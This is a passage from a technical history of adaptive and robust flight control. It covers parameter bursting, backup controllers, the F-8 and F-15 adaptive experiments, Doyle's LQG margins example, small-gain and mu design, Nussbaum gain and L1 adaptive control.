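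Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, shows that bursting is a much more general problem. He considers any estimator that learns an unknown θ from measurements y = wθ + d, converges to the right answer when the data are exact and varied, and keeps its estimate within a known range. For every such estimator and every bound on the disturbance d, however small, some signals cause bursts as large as the range of θ allows.

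His construction has two steps. To illustrate them, suppose the true θ is 1 and the known range is 0 to 10.

- For a while, the input is tiny, w = 0.01 sin t, and the disturbance is d = 0.09 sin t. The measurement is then 0.10 sin t, which is exactly what a plant with θ = 10 would produce without a disturbance. The estimate converges to 10.
- Then w jumps to 1. The estimator predicts an output of about 10 and the plant produces about 1, so the error is 9.

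If the large input continues to vary, the estimator then relearns θ = 1, and the sequence can start again. If the disturbance is a hundred times smaller, w must also be a hundred times smaller in the first step, but nothing else changes. Only the width of the range limits the size of the bursts, so a designer who knows more about the plant beforehand can make them smaller.

A dead zone wider than the disturbance prevents this particular burst, because an estimate near 1 would produce errors too small to trigger adaptation. But Tsakalis proves that dead zones fail when θ changes slowly. If the input is zero for a while, θ can move from one end of its range to the other without affecting any measurement, and the error appears when the input returns. This limitation is serious because slowly changing plants are the usual reason to use an adaptive controller. Other researchers had reduced the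 peaks with a form of high-gain feedback, but this reduces robustness and brings back the limit on gain that motivated adaptation.

Worst-case constructions like this need an unlucky combination of disturbance and input, and they don't show how often bursts occur in practice. But the conditions that favour bursts are ordinary. A plant that runs at a constant setting for hours and then receives a large command has gone through both steps.

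### What the repaired proofs guarantee

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the aim of robust adaptive control as keeping all signals bounded, with errors proportional to the size of the disturbances, unmodeled dynamics and parameter changes. Tsakalis points out that the proofs typically establish this proportionality only for the root-mean-square error, a kind of long-run average. An error of 10 that lasts one second in every 10,000 has a root-mean-square value of 0.1. That may be acceptable in paint production, but for an aircraft near the ground, one second of such error may be too long.

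The guarantee also depends on prior knowledge. The standard model-reference designs still require the designer to know the sign of the control action and the facts about poles and zeros that the 1980 proofs assumed, though now only for the modelled part of the plant. The zeros must also be stable, meaning the controller can cancel them without some internal quantity growing unseen. Hidden dynamics are now allowed, but they must be small, or fast compared with the modelled part. Projection also needs a range for the parameters, and the dead zone needs a bound on the disturbance.

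This is close to the information a robust designer uses, although the adaptive designer may allow for a much larger set of plants. In exchange, the proofs give bounds whose constants are often too large to predict how a particular aircraft or machine would behave, whereas a fixed linear design has stability margins that an engineer can measure.

### Keeping a backup controller

Rohrs and colleagues ended the 1985 paper with practical advice that the 1983 version lacks. They wrote that until the problem of disturbances was solved, engineers should consider the algorithms only where they could guarantee stable control by other means, such as switching to "known stable backup controllers" or other safety nets. They did not say how the switch should work, and they left the choice of safety nets to later research.

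Drift makes the switch hard to time, because the error shrinks until the loop becomes unstable. In the scalar example, the swings take about a minute and a half to grow tenfold after K passes 16.2. A monitor that tracks only x would react late, but one that also tracks K could switch to a fixed gain of 6 many minutes earlier. Phase reversal is harder to catch by monitoring the gains, which looked safe in the first Rohrs run when the signals diverged. The backup must also replace the adaptive gain instead of adding to it. The X-15's parallel fixed-gain channels only kept the total gain from falling too low, so they did not help when it was too high.

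Athans returned to the counterexample a quarter of a century later with a formal version of the advice. *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, a 2009 conference paper he wrote with Rosa, Shamma and others, lets an ordinary adaptive law choose the controller while a second algorithm, the overlay, judges each choice by its results. After a controller has run for a trial period, the overlay compares the recent size of the plant's inputs and outputs with their size before the trial. If they have not shrunk by a set factor, apart from an allowance for disturbances, the overlay disqualifies the controller. When it has disqualified every controller, it reinstates them all with a longer trial and a larger allowance. The overlay uses no model of the plant and no bound on the disturbance.

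Rosa and colleagues tested the overlay on the run with a command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t. They limited both gains to between −50 and 50 and divided that range into steps of 2. Without the overlay, the loop became unstable within 500 seconds. With it, the output swung at times but stayed bounded for the full 2,000 seconds, and the overlay intervened only twice. This is one simulation of an example whose failure was already well understood, and Rosa and colleagues note that capping the gains would also have kept it stable. However, caps that are too wide would not prevent the instability, and caps that are too narrow would make the control poor, so the overlay's contribution is to find the limits during operation.

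The method has two conditions that apply to backup controllers generally. At least one controller on the list must be able to stabilise the actual plant, so someone must have designed it beforehand. The trial must also be much shorter than the time a bad controller takes to do damage. Rosa and colleagues warn that if the signals grow quickly and the trial is long, the overlay eventually finds a stable controller, but only after swings that no real machine could tolerate.

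## Fixed designs: gain schedules, worst-case control and their limits

The designer of any fixed controller, including a backup that takes over when the main one has failed, has to decide beforehand which plants it may have to control. Covering a wider set of plants usually reduces accuracy. In the 1970s NASA paid two teams to develop adaptive alternatives to a gain schedule on a jet fighter, and their work shows how well the schedule already worked.

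### Adaptive laws and gain schedules on the F-8

The aircraft was an F-8C that NASA had rebuilt with digital fly-by-wire control, in which a computer reads the pilot's stick and moves the control surfaces through electrical signals. NASA's Dryden centre flew the system from 1972 to 1980, according to Jarvis and Szalai's *Ground and Flight Test Experience with a Triply Redundant Digital Fly-by-Wire Control*. In *NASA's advanced control law program for the F-8 digital fly-by-wire aircraft*, Elliott (1977) explains that NASA's Langley centre promoted advanced control laws that might fly on the aircraft. Langley also supported adaptive designs from Honeywell and MIT.

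NASA's guidelines barred both teams from using sensors for airspeed, altitude and the angle of the oncoming air, which left them mainly gyros and accelerometers. Without air data, they could not use a conventional gain schedule either.

Athans, Greene and colleagues presented MIT's design in *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft* in December 1975. They had data for 16 flight conditions, 11 of them subsonic, and judged that the aircraft's behaviour changed too much between conditions for one set of gains. Pilots also want different responses at different speeds. The team therefore designed a fixed controller for each condition and ran the controllers in parallel, a method called *multiple-model adaptive control*.

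Each controller contains a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement from a model of the aircraft in that one condition. Suppose filter i misses by rᵢ and its expected squared miss is Sᵢ. The computer then updates the probability pᵢ that the aircraft is in condition i by multiplying it:

pᵢ → pᵢ · exp(−rᵢ²/2Sᵢ)/√Sᵢ

It rescales the results to add up to one, then uses these probabilities as weights to average the controllers' commands. For example, suppose two filters both have S = 1, and one misses by 0.5 and the other by 1.5. One measurement multiplies the odds in favour of the better filter by about 2.7. The design took eight measurements a second, so after one second of such misses the odds are about 3,000 to 1.

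Honeywell had built the X-15's MH-96, and its candidates for the F-8 included the same idea of adjusting the gain by means of a self-sustaining oscillation. Stein and Hartmann (1977), in *F-8C Adaptive Flight Control Extensions*, report that the company preferred *maximum likelihood estimation*, which looks for the parameter values that make the observed measurements most probable. Five Kalman filters, each at a fixed set of parameter values, were enough for the F-8's whole flight envelope. For each filter the computer keeps a running score, here written for a single measured quantity:

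L = ½ Σ (r²/S + ln S)

A low score means a good fit. The computer picks the filter with the lowest score and takes one step from that filter's parameter value θᵢ towards the minimum:

θ̂ = θᵢ − L′(θᵢ)/L″(θᵢ)

If L were exactly a parabola, this step would land on the minimum. Honeywell's engineers avoided further steps because they did not want the aircraft's computer to iterate in flight.

Honeywell's adaptive controller used an ordinary gain schedule. The gains depended on one number, the elevator's effectiveness, meaning how strongly a given deflection pitches the aircraft. The computer estimated this number from the aircraft's motion instead of using a reading from an air-pressure probe.

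### How good the estimates were

In Honeywell's simulations, with test signals small enough for normal operation, the estimate of elevator effectiveness was typically wrong by 10 to 20 per cent and the estimate of airspeed by 20 to 30 per cent. *Adaptive control laws for F-8 flight test* (Stein, Hartmann and Hendrick, 1977) also describes an evaluation of the complete design on a Langley simulator.

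Hartmann and Stein (1981), in *F-8C Adaptive Control Law Refinement and Software Development*, then ran the estimator on recordings from real F-8 flights. The results for eleven test points were reasonable, with one exception. On that manoeuvre, the accelerometer signal contained an unexplained oscillation, and the estimate of elevator effectiveness was about 50 per cent higher than in a nearly identical flight condition. They expected this to cause no stability problem. If the gain is inversely proportional to the estimate, an estimate 50 per cent too high cuts the loop gain by a third. An estimate 20 per cent too low raises it by a quarter, and a loop with a gain margin of two would remain stable.

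In another recording, the aircraft accelerated from Mach 0.85 to 1.15 while descending from 41,000 to 23,000 feet, then slowed down again. For about the first ten seconds, the estimated dynamic pressure was far off because the pilot was hardly moving the controls. After that, the error was about 20 per cent. The initial error reflects the same need for persistent excitation that Åström had raised against the Rohrs example. To address this, Honeywell added a small random test signal to the pitch command, and Hartmann and Stein judged the software ready for flight tests.

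The theory of maximum likelihood estimation also assumes that the parameters stay constant and weights old measurements as heavily as new ones, which causes large errors when the aircraft changes speed and height. In practice, Honeywell's estimator gave old measurements less weight. Stein and Hartmann found that the estimator followed changing parameters significantly better when another Kalman filter replaced the single step towards the minimum. A schedule driven by air data avoids this problem because a probe measures the current pressure whether or not the pilot moves the stick.

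The F-8 work does not show that the aircraft needed adaptation, because NASA's guidelines had removed the measurement on which a schedule depends. Stein and Hartmann say that air-data schedules could already meet the performance requirements of aircraft like the F-8. They saw the main benefit of adaptive control for such aircraft as eliminating the air-data schedule, and expected this to matter more on future aircraft for which gain adjustment would be critical to flight. This is a reasonable engineering argument, since a probe can fail and an aircraft whose stability depends on its reading needs several. However, it concerns sensor reliability rather than control performance, and the X-15's pilots had found that adaptation brought only small benefits in normal flight.

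Mekel and Nachmias combined the two approaches in *An Adaptive Learning Control System for Aircraft*, designing a controller for the F-8 that keeps a gain schedule and learns corrections to it. Such a controller can use the schedule's stored gains immediately, without waiting for an estimate to converge.

### An optimal controller with no margin

MIT's controllers for the F-8 were *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) designs. The designer assumes a linear plant with random disturbances of known strength, and chooses penalties for squared errors and squared control effort. Standard equations then give a fixed controller that minimizes the average penalty for the assumed plant. A Kalman filter estimates any quantities that the sensors do not measure.

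In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published a short paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, on how much error in the model such a controller tolerates. Its abstract consists of three words: "There are none." He proved this with one example that has two moving quantities:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂' = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v

The controller measures only y, and w and v are random noise with strengths σ and 1. The penalty is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². With q = σ = 60, the optimal controller is u = −10(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the Kalman filter's estimates of x₁ and x₂. The filter corrects each estimate by 10 times the difference between the measured and predicted y.

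Now suppose that the actuator is m times as strong as the designer assumed. The loop's characteristic equation becomes

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (16 + 200(m − 1))s + (1 − 100(m − 1)) = 0

The last coefficient turns negative when m exceeds 1.01, so an actuator just over 1 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable. An actuator about 7 per cent too weak also makes it unstable. With q = σ = 9,996, the upper tolerance shrinks to about a hundredth of a per cent, and it approaches zero as q and σ increase further.

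The problem comes from combining the optimal gains with the filter. If sensors measured both x₁ and x₂, the same gains would give s² + (10m − 2)s + 1 = 0, which is stable for every m above 0.2. The filter instead estimates x₂ using a plant model in which the actuator carries out the controller's commands exactly. When the actuator does not, the estimate is wrong, and the high gains amplify the error.

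Doyle built his example to be fragile, and many LQG controllers have ample margins. His proof means the designer still has to check the margins of each one, including every controller in a bank like MIT's. A fixed controller derived from a model can be as sensitive to small errors in that model as the adaptive algorithms Rohrs tested four years later.

### Designing for a stated set of plants

The remedy is to account for the model's errors in the design problem. Fradkov and Polyak, in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, describe robustness as the search for properties that hold for all admissible uncertainties, where the designer specifies which uncertainties are admissible.

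A designer can describe the uncertainty in a system by giving a range for each coefficient of its characteristic equation. In 1978 the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Kharitonov proved that the designer then has to check only four equations, however many coefficients there are. Each of the four sets every coefficient to one end of its range, in a fixed pattern. If all four are stable, so is every equation whose coefficients lie within the ranges.

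The scalar example with two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds shows the theorem's strength and its weakness. For a general a and gain k, the characteristic equation is

0.01s³ + (0.2 − 0.01a)s² + (1 − 0.2a)s + (k − a) = 0

Let a lie between −1 and 3. Of Kharitonov's four equations, the one that sets the upper limit on k has the lowest values of the two middle coefficients, 0.17 and 0.4, and the highest value of the last, k + 1. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, it is stable if 0.17 × 0.4 exceeds 0.01(k + 1), so k must be below 5.8. The true limit is 9.8, and the theorem gives a lower figure because it combines the lowest middle coefficients, which occur at a = 3, with the highest last coefficient, which occurs at a = −1. No plant has both values of a. Fradkov and Polyak report that Kharitonov's theorem fell short of high hopes because it did not extend to uncertain matrices, to more complicated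 dependence on the parameters, or to discrete-time systems.

A more general approach limits how wrong the model may be at each frequency. Write the real plant as P(1 + E), where P is the designer's model and E is its relative error. Let C be the controller, and let T = PC/(1 + PC) be the response of the loop to commands if the model were exact. If that loop is stable, and E is stable too, the *small-gain condition* guarantees stability for the real plant when

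|E| · |T| < 1 at every frequency

This is because the error E forms a feedback loop with the rest of the system. A signal that goes round this loop once comes back multiplied by E and T. If it always comes back smaller, it dies out whatever its phase.

In the scalar example with a = 1, a designer who leaves out the two lags works with P = 1/(s − 1). The relative error is then E = 1/(0.1s + 1)² − 1, and its size exceeds 1 above about 7 radians per second. The small-gain condition holds for gains up to about 16.18, which is almost the exact stability limit of 16.2. The guarantee also covers every other hidden lag or vibration whose relative error is no larger at any frequency. Unlike the proofs that Rohrs attacked, the small-gain condition depends only on the size of the hidden dynamics, not their phase.

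However, the guarantee limits accuracy. The fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback is S = 1/(1 + PC), and S + T = 1 at every frequency. At frequencies where the model may be wrong by more than 100 per cent, T has to be smaller than 1, so the controller cannot remove the whole disturbance.

*H-infinity* design turns this trade-off into an optimisation. The designer chooses one weight to express how small S should be at each frequency, and another for the size of the possible model error. An algorithm then searches for the controller that minimises the highest value of the weighted responses over all frequencies, a measure called the H-infinity norm. LQG design instead minimises an average under assumed noise.

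The small-gain condition can also be too cautious. Suppose k = 5, the lags are modelled exactly, and the only uncertainty is in a, which the designer believes to be 1. The condition then guarantees stability for errors in a up to 2.23, and so for a up to 3.23, but the loop is actually stable for every a below 5. The condition is too cautious here because it also allows for errors that delay the signal, which an error in a constant cannot do.

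To use Doyle's *structured singular value*, usually written µ, the designer lists each uncertain element, where it enters the loop and whether it is a constant or a dynamic effect. µ is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest combination of these errors that destabilises the loop, so the loop stays stable for the whole set when µ is below 1 at every frequency. Computing µ exactly is very hard when there are many uncertain elements, so engineers usually work with upper and lower bounds. Methods that design a controller for a low µ improve the controller in alternating steps and may not reach the best one.

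### How far a single gain reaches

For the scalar plant with two lags, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion gives the exact range of stable gains for every a below 5:

a < k < 0.2(10 − a)²

At a = 1, k must lie between 1 and 16.2. The two limits move closer together as a rises, and both equal 5 at a = 5. The gain k = 5 therefore stabilises every plant with a below 5, including those that are stable without control. When a is 5 or more, the coefficient 1 − 0.2a is zero or negative, and no value of k gives a stable loop.

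The adaptive law u = −Kx cannot do better than a fixed gain, because it changes only K. If a is below 5, a fixed gain of 5 is enough for stability, and if a is 5 or more, no constant gain stabilizes the plant. Stabilizing a plant with a of 5 or more requires a different form of controller. For example, a fixed controller that also responds to the rate of change of x, with a gain of 1, stabilizes a plant with a = 6 for k between 6 and 17.2.

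Adaptation can improve accuracy in this example. Suppose a lies anywhere between −10 and 4, a constant disturbance of 1 acts on the plant, and the gain k must be able to rise by half before the loop becomes unstable. The plant at a = 4 then allows a gain of at most 4.8, and a single fixed controller has to use that value everywhere. A second design splits the range at a = 0 and uses a gain of 13.3 for the lower part. The remaining deviation of x is 1/(k − a), so the higher gain makes it smaller there.

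| a | One fixed gain | Two gains, split at a = 0 | Gain chosen for the exact a |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Choosing the gain according to the value of a reduces the deviation for the easier plants, by a factor of about four at a = −10. It changes nothing at a = 4, because the fixed design was already the best for that plant. Adapting the gain therefore helps a designer who cares about typical performance, but not one judged only on the worst case. Adding a term that accumulates the error would remove this deviation even with fixed gains, but it would not remove the effect of disturbances that keep changing.

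The second design also carries a risk that the fixed one lacks. If the controller applies the gain of 13.3 when a is really 4, the loop oscillates, and the swings grow about tenfold in two and a half seconds. The controller has to detect the mistake well before then.

In *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control* (2006), Sajjad Fekri, Athans and António Pascoal start adaptive design from this kind of comparison. They first use µ to design the best single fixed controller for the whole range of the unknown parameter. They then split the range into the fewest parts that let each part's own robust controller reach a chosen share of the performance possible if the parameter were known. Kalman filters assign probabilities to the parts, and these probabilities weight the controllers' commands, much as in MIT's F-8 design. In simulations of masses joined by springs, with one uncertain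 spring, the multiple-model controller suppressed disturbances better than the best fixed one.

This is a stronger test than most earlier work on adaptive control used, because it compares the adaptive controller with a fixed one designed with equal care. The evidence is still limited to simulations by the method's inventors, and the advantage depends on the filters' assumptions about noise and disturbances being accurate enough to identify the right part of the range. Making each local controller robust is not enough to make the combined system robust, because the probabilities that weight the controllers change over time. A designer can still report the comparison before building anything, and can drop the adaptive version if the fixed controller performs nearly as well.

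### When the sign is unknown

There is one case in which no fixed linear controller works at all. Suppose the control action may push in either direction:

x' = ax + bu, with a > 0 and b either +1 or −1

Something similar happens when an aircraft flies so fast that the air load on an aileron twists the wing and reverses the aileron's effect. Åström's phase rule already excludes a fixed high-gain controller in this case, and a short proof excludes every linear controller with constant parameters.

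- Any such controller has the form u = −(N(s)/D(s))x, where N and D are polynomials, N has no higher degree than D, and the leading coefficient of D is 1.
- The loop's characteristic polynomial is (s − a)D(s) + bN(s).
- At s = a the first term vanishes, which leaves bN(a). For b = +1 this is N(a), and for b = −1 it is −N(a).
- Unless N(a) is zero, one of the two polynomials is therefore negative at s = a. Its value is positive for very large s, so it must cross zero somewhere above a. That crossing is a positive root, and the loop is unstable.
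- If N(a) is zero, both polynomials have a root at a itself, and both loops are unstable.

A more complicated fixed controller, with more filters or a higher order, makes no difference to the argument. But the proof does not apply to controllers that are nonlinear, and this leaves room for adaptation. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that an adaptive law can stabilise the plant without knowing the sign of b. A common version of his idea is

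u = k² cos(k) · x, with k' = x²

As k rises, the factor k² cos k swings between positive and negative values of growing size, so the controller tries one direction, then the other, more strongly each time. To see why it succeeds, multiply the plant's equation by x. The rate of change of x²/2 is then (a + bk² cos k)x², which equals (a + bk² cos k)k'. Integrating from a start at k = 0 gives

x²/2 = x₀²/2 + ak + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

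If k grew without limit, the term bk² sin k would eventually become negative enough to outweigh all the other terms, whatever the sign of b. The right-hand side would then be negative, which is impossible because the left-hand side is half a square. So k stays bounded, and x goes to zero by the same reasoning as in the first scalar example.

Nussbaum's law spends some time pushing the wrong way, and x grows while it does. With a = 1 and x starting at 1, x peaks at about 2.3 if b is +1. If b is −1, x reaches about 7.1 before the factor changes sign for good. Under the ordinary adaptive law, which is given the sign of b, x reaches only 1.4. In the b = −1 case, the feedback gain under Nussbaum's law settles at about 37. With the two actuator lags, the plant is stable only for gains up to 16.2, so Nussbaum's law would destabilise it.

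Nussbaum's result proves that adaptation can do something no fixed linear controller can. The law is still impractical as an autopilot, because few aircraft can tolerate a sevenfold growth of an upset, and any engineer who could measure the sign would do so. A controller that made a brief, small test push and then chose between two fixed gains would usually do far less harm, although it too would change its behaviour in response to data.

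### Accidents under fixed laws

Aircraft with fixed controllers have crashed too. The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen, a fighter designed to be unstable in pitch at low speed, needs constant corrections from its flight computer, and its control laws were not adaptive. In February 1989 the first prototype crashed while landing at Linköping, after the pilot and the control system fell into a growing oscillation. In August 1993 another Gripen went out of control during a display over Stockholm, and the pilot ejected. He had made large, quick stick movements, and the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and lagged behind the commands, as the X-15's tail did in that aircraft's last seconds. Lars Rådeström flew both Gripens and survived both crashes.

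Engineers call such events *pilot-induced oscillations*. *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995) collects recordings of them from many aircraft, including the B-52, the Space Shuttle and NASA's fly-by-wire F-8. Its main worked example of rate limiting is a landing by the first X-15, which did not have the adaptive MH-96, so rate limiting is dangerous even without an adaptive controller. At the time of the study, the American military standard for flying qualities did not address actuator rate limits.

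Klyde and colleagues add that these oscillations are hard to predict because the human pilot adapts. A pilot trying to hold a tight path near the ground may react more strongly, which raises the gain of the whole loop even though the controller's gains are constant. Testing the controller alone will not reveal this. Robust design can include the pilot only by specifying a range of pilot behaviour, which is harder to bound than the properties of an actuator.

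The actuator's speed also sets a limit that depends on no control law. In the scalar example without lags, let u start at zero and change by at most R per second. The best possible response to an upset x₀ is to move u at full speed in the right direction, which gives

x(t) = e^(at) · (x₀ − R∫₀ᵗ τe^(−aτ) dτ)

The integral cannot exceed 1/a², so x can return to zero only if x₀ is smaller than R/a². With R = 1, the plant can recover from upsets smaller than 0.25 when a = 2, but only from those smaller than about 0.06 when a = 4. Doubling a therefore quarters this limit, whether the controller is fixed or adaptive.

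## Adaptive flight control tested again: the F-15, the F/A-18 and the L1 method

Honeywell's F-8 design let the adaptation choose the controller's gains. From the late 1990s, engineers tried a more cautious arrangement, in which a fixed controller flies the aircraft and an adaptive law adds a correction to its commands:

u = u_fixed + u_adaptive

Engineers call this *adaptive augmentation* of a *baseline controller*. The baseline leaves little error while the aircraft behaves as its designers expected, so the correction stays small unless something like a jammed control surface makes the error grow. The crew can switch the correction off and still have a working controller, at least for an undamaged aircraft. The arrangement also makes adaptation harder to justify, because a good baseline leaves little to improve until something breaks.

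### Boeing's X-36 and JDAM

The X-36 was a remotely piloted, 28 per cent scale model of a tailless fighter. According to NASA, it made two flights in December 1998 with RESTORE, Air Force software that used a neural network to compensate for damaged or faulty flaps, ailerons and rudders. Boeing also developed adaptive laws for the JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one.

Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois, who later worked with Boeing and NASA on adaptive control, summarises both programmes in her lecture slides. In her account, they showed that designers did not need wind-tunnel tests to determine an aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients. Those tests would have cost Boeing an estimated 8 to 10 million dollars. The Air Force had hoped for a similar saving in development costs in 1959.

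The programmes also showed that the adaptive control laws could handle only slowly changing uncertainty, and that nobody could predict how the aircraft would behave while the parameters were still changing. Faster adaptation made the control signal oscillate and reduced the delay that the loop could tolerate. Engineers had to run many expensive simulations to find the best adaptation rate. Hovakimyan sums up the problem with a question from Boeing: "How fast to adapt to be robust?"

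A small example shows why speed costs robustness. Suppose an aircraft under its baseline controller loses a deviation e at the rate m, the command r is constant, and Parks's law adapts one gain. If φ is the error in that gain, then

e' = −me + rφ, φ' = −γre

Without delay, this loop is stable for every adaptation gain γ. But when γ is large, it oscillates at about r√γ radians per second, and a delay of about m/(γr²) seconds is enough to destabilise it. With m = 1 and r = 1, a γ of 100 gives an oscillation at 10 radians per second and a tolerable delay of a hundredth of a second. Raising γ to 10,000 increases the frequency to 100 radians per second and cuts the tolerable delay to a ten-thousandth of a second, which is shorter than the delay in any aircraft's actuators.

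### A neural network on the F-15

NASA's next test, around 2006, had a pilot on board. The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 whose computer could freeze the left half of the horizontal tail, called a *stabilator*, as if it had jammed. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe the design and two test pilots' assessments of it in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

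The baseline was a *dynamic inversion* controller, which contains a simplified model of the aircraft. It calculates the rotation the pilot's command calls for, then solves the model's equations backwards to find the surface positions that should produce it. If the model is x' = âx + b̂u and the desired rate of change is v, the controller sets u = (v − âx)/b̂. Ordinary feedback on the remaining error makes up for the model's simplifications. With one stabilator frozen, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft.

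The neural network was simple by today's standards. Each of its three parts, for pitch, roll and yaw, multiplied a handful of signals by adjustable weights and added up the results. The weights changed 80 times a second according to a gradient law with the e-modification, the leak that stops when the error vanishes. The engineers added two more of the repairs that followed the Rohrs counterexample:

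- Dead zones switched learning off for small errors. To set their width, the team simulated moderately aggressive manoeuvres and took 120 per cent of the errors that appeared.
- Caps limited the size of every weight.

The network ran on a single research processor, while the aircraft's flight-critical computers enforced limits and ran safety monitors.

The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 means uncontrollable. Ratings up to 3 count as Level 1, or satisfactory. With a healthy aircraft, both pilots gave a 2 for holding position precisely. Their ratings for the same task with a frozen stabilator were:

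| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim position | A | 5, and 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Trim position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

NASA had challenged the team to show an improvement of one full handling level. Most ratings without adaptation were already Level 1, which left little room for that. Pilot A had struggled on his first attempt, describing a "real huge PIO [pilot-induced oscillation] tendency". When he tried the same failure again on a later day, he found it much easier. The pilots had unconsciously learned to push the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll.

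This habit may also have misled the network. If a pilot always combines pitch with roll, the two motions rise and fall together, so the data cannot show which one causes an error. Åström had raised the same objection to the Rohrs example.

### Why the F-15 oscillated in roll

Adaptation helped in pitch. On one flight, Pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like the undamaged one. The recorded weights support this. The frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly to the stick rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands fell by about 30 per cent near that frequency. But Pilot B ran into roll oscillations on two of his three flights with the network on.

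To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights at the end of each flight, held them constant in a linear model of the aircraft, and varied them one at a time. The largest contributor was a weight in the pitch network that fed the roll rate into the pitch command. It was there to stop the nose from moving when the pilot rolled, and it did reduce that coupling. But with one stabilator frozen, moving the other to control pitch also rolls the aircraft, so the weight distorted the roll response. When they set the weight to zero, the roll response looked normal again, but the coupling came back.

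A different weight, in the roll network, could have repaired the roll response without any apparent drawback. It needed to go from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50, but it hardly moved during the task because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The engineers had sized the dead zone for larger manoeuvres than those in formation flying, which consists mostly of small corrections in pitch.

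So the dead zone, which prevents parameter drift, also prevented useful learning in one axis while the other kept adapting. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend smaller dead zones, balanced against the risk of making the system oversensitive. One pitch weight also reached its limit, and a higher limit might have improved the tracking.

Two pilots and a handful of flights are too few to conclude that the network made the aircraft worse in general, but they do show that an adaptive law can trigger the kind of oscillation that destroyed two Gripens flying under fixed laws. NASA also tested failures other than a jammed tail. In slides on the same project, Bosworth describes one in which engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how strongly its small forward wings responded to the angle of the oncoming air. With that failure, the network improved the stability margins.

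### Fewer parameters on the F/A-18

NASA's next experiments, around 2010 and 2011, tested how little adaptation would be enough. The F/A-18's baseline controller again used dynamic inversion. Miller reports in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* that the aircraft handled well with it throughout the tested conditions, with some notable deficiencies, and that the flights agreed with the simulations.

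In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues added three adaptive laws to the baseline controller, one at a time. The simplest had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll, updated by a basic gradient law. Another updated the same two parameters with a more elaborate law, and the most complex used that law with a further parameter on each axis. The researchers tested these laws with the aircraft's damping reduced in pitch and roll. In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues compared three laws with the baseline alone when a failure made pitch and roll interfere with each other, which had been the hard case on the F-15.

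A small law is well suited to reduced damping, because the missing damping is a single number times the rate of rotation. It is also much easier to check. Testing the loop's stability at 20 values of each parameter takes 400 combinations for two parameters and 160,000 for four. The analysis of the F-15's roll oscillation listed nine important weights, which would take about 500 billion. This check treats the parameters as constant, so it misses the effects of changes in them, but it would have revealed the F-15's bad combination of weights.

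NASA later used an F/A-18 to test an adaptive augmentation for the Space Launch System, its rocket for missions to the Moon. Dennehy published a report on those tests in 2014.

### L1 adaptive control: estimate fast, act slowly

Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao proposed *L1 adaptive control* as an answer to Boeing's question about speed. The method updates its estimate of the uncertainty as fast as the computer allows, but passes the resulting command through a low-pass filter, which removes quick changes before they reach the actuators. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) describe the aim as guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation.

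The scalar plant x' = ax + u shows how the parts fit together. The designer wants x to decay at a chosen rate m. If a were known, the control u = −θx with θ = a + m would achieve this. Since a is unknown, the controller does three things:

- It runs a *predictor*, a copy of the plant with the current estimate θ̂ in place of the unknown: x̂' = −mx̂ + u + θ̂x.
- It corrects the estimate whenever the prediction x̂ differs from the measurement x: θ̂' = −γx(x̂ − x).
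- It filters the control: u' = −k(u + θ̂x).

The last line makes u follow −θ̂x with a lag. It passes components of −θ̂x with frequencies well below k radians per second almost unchanged and nearly removes those well above k.

The predictor keeps the fast loop inside the computer. Subtracting the plant's equation from the predictor's gives an equation for the prediction error x̃ = x̂ − x:

x̃' = −mx̃ + (θ̂ − θ)x

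The control u cancels because it enters both equations. The estimate can therefore oscillate at high frequency without shaking the aircraft. Letting k grow without limit removes the filter and brings back ordinary adaptive control, with its vanishing tolerance for delay.

The L1 method is named after the *L1 norm* used in its stability condition. This norm is the area under the absolute value of a system's response to a brief impulse. The designer must choose k large enough that the norm of the part the filter fails to cancel, multiplied by the largest possible θ, stays below one.

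### L1 in flight

*Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010) describes a flight version of the Rohrs counterexample. Lena Valavani, who wrote the original with Rohrs, was on the team. They used a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot as the baseline controller, and the adaptive law adjusted the turn rate requested from the autopilot. In software, the team inserted hidden dynamics between the aircraft's measured turn rate and the adaptive law. One version added lag at frequencies the aircraft responded to, and another imitated a lightly damped vibration of the airframe. In a further test, the team locked the left aileron.

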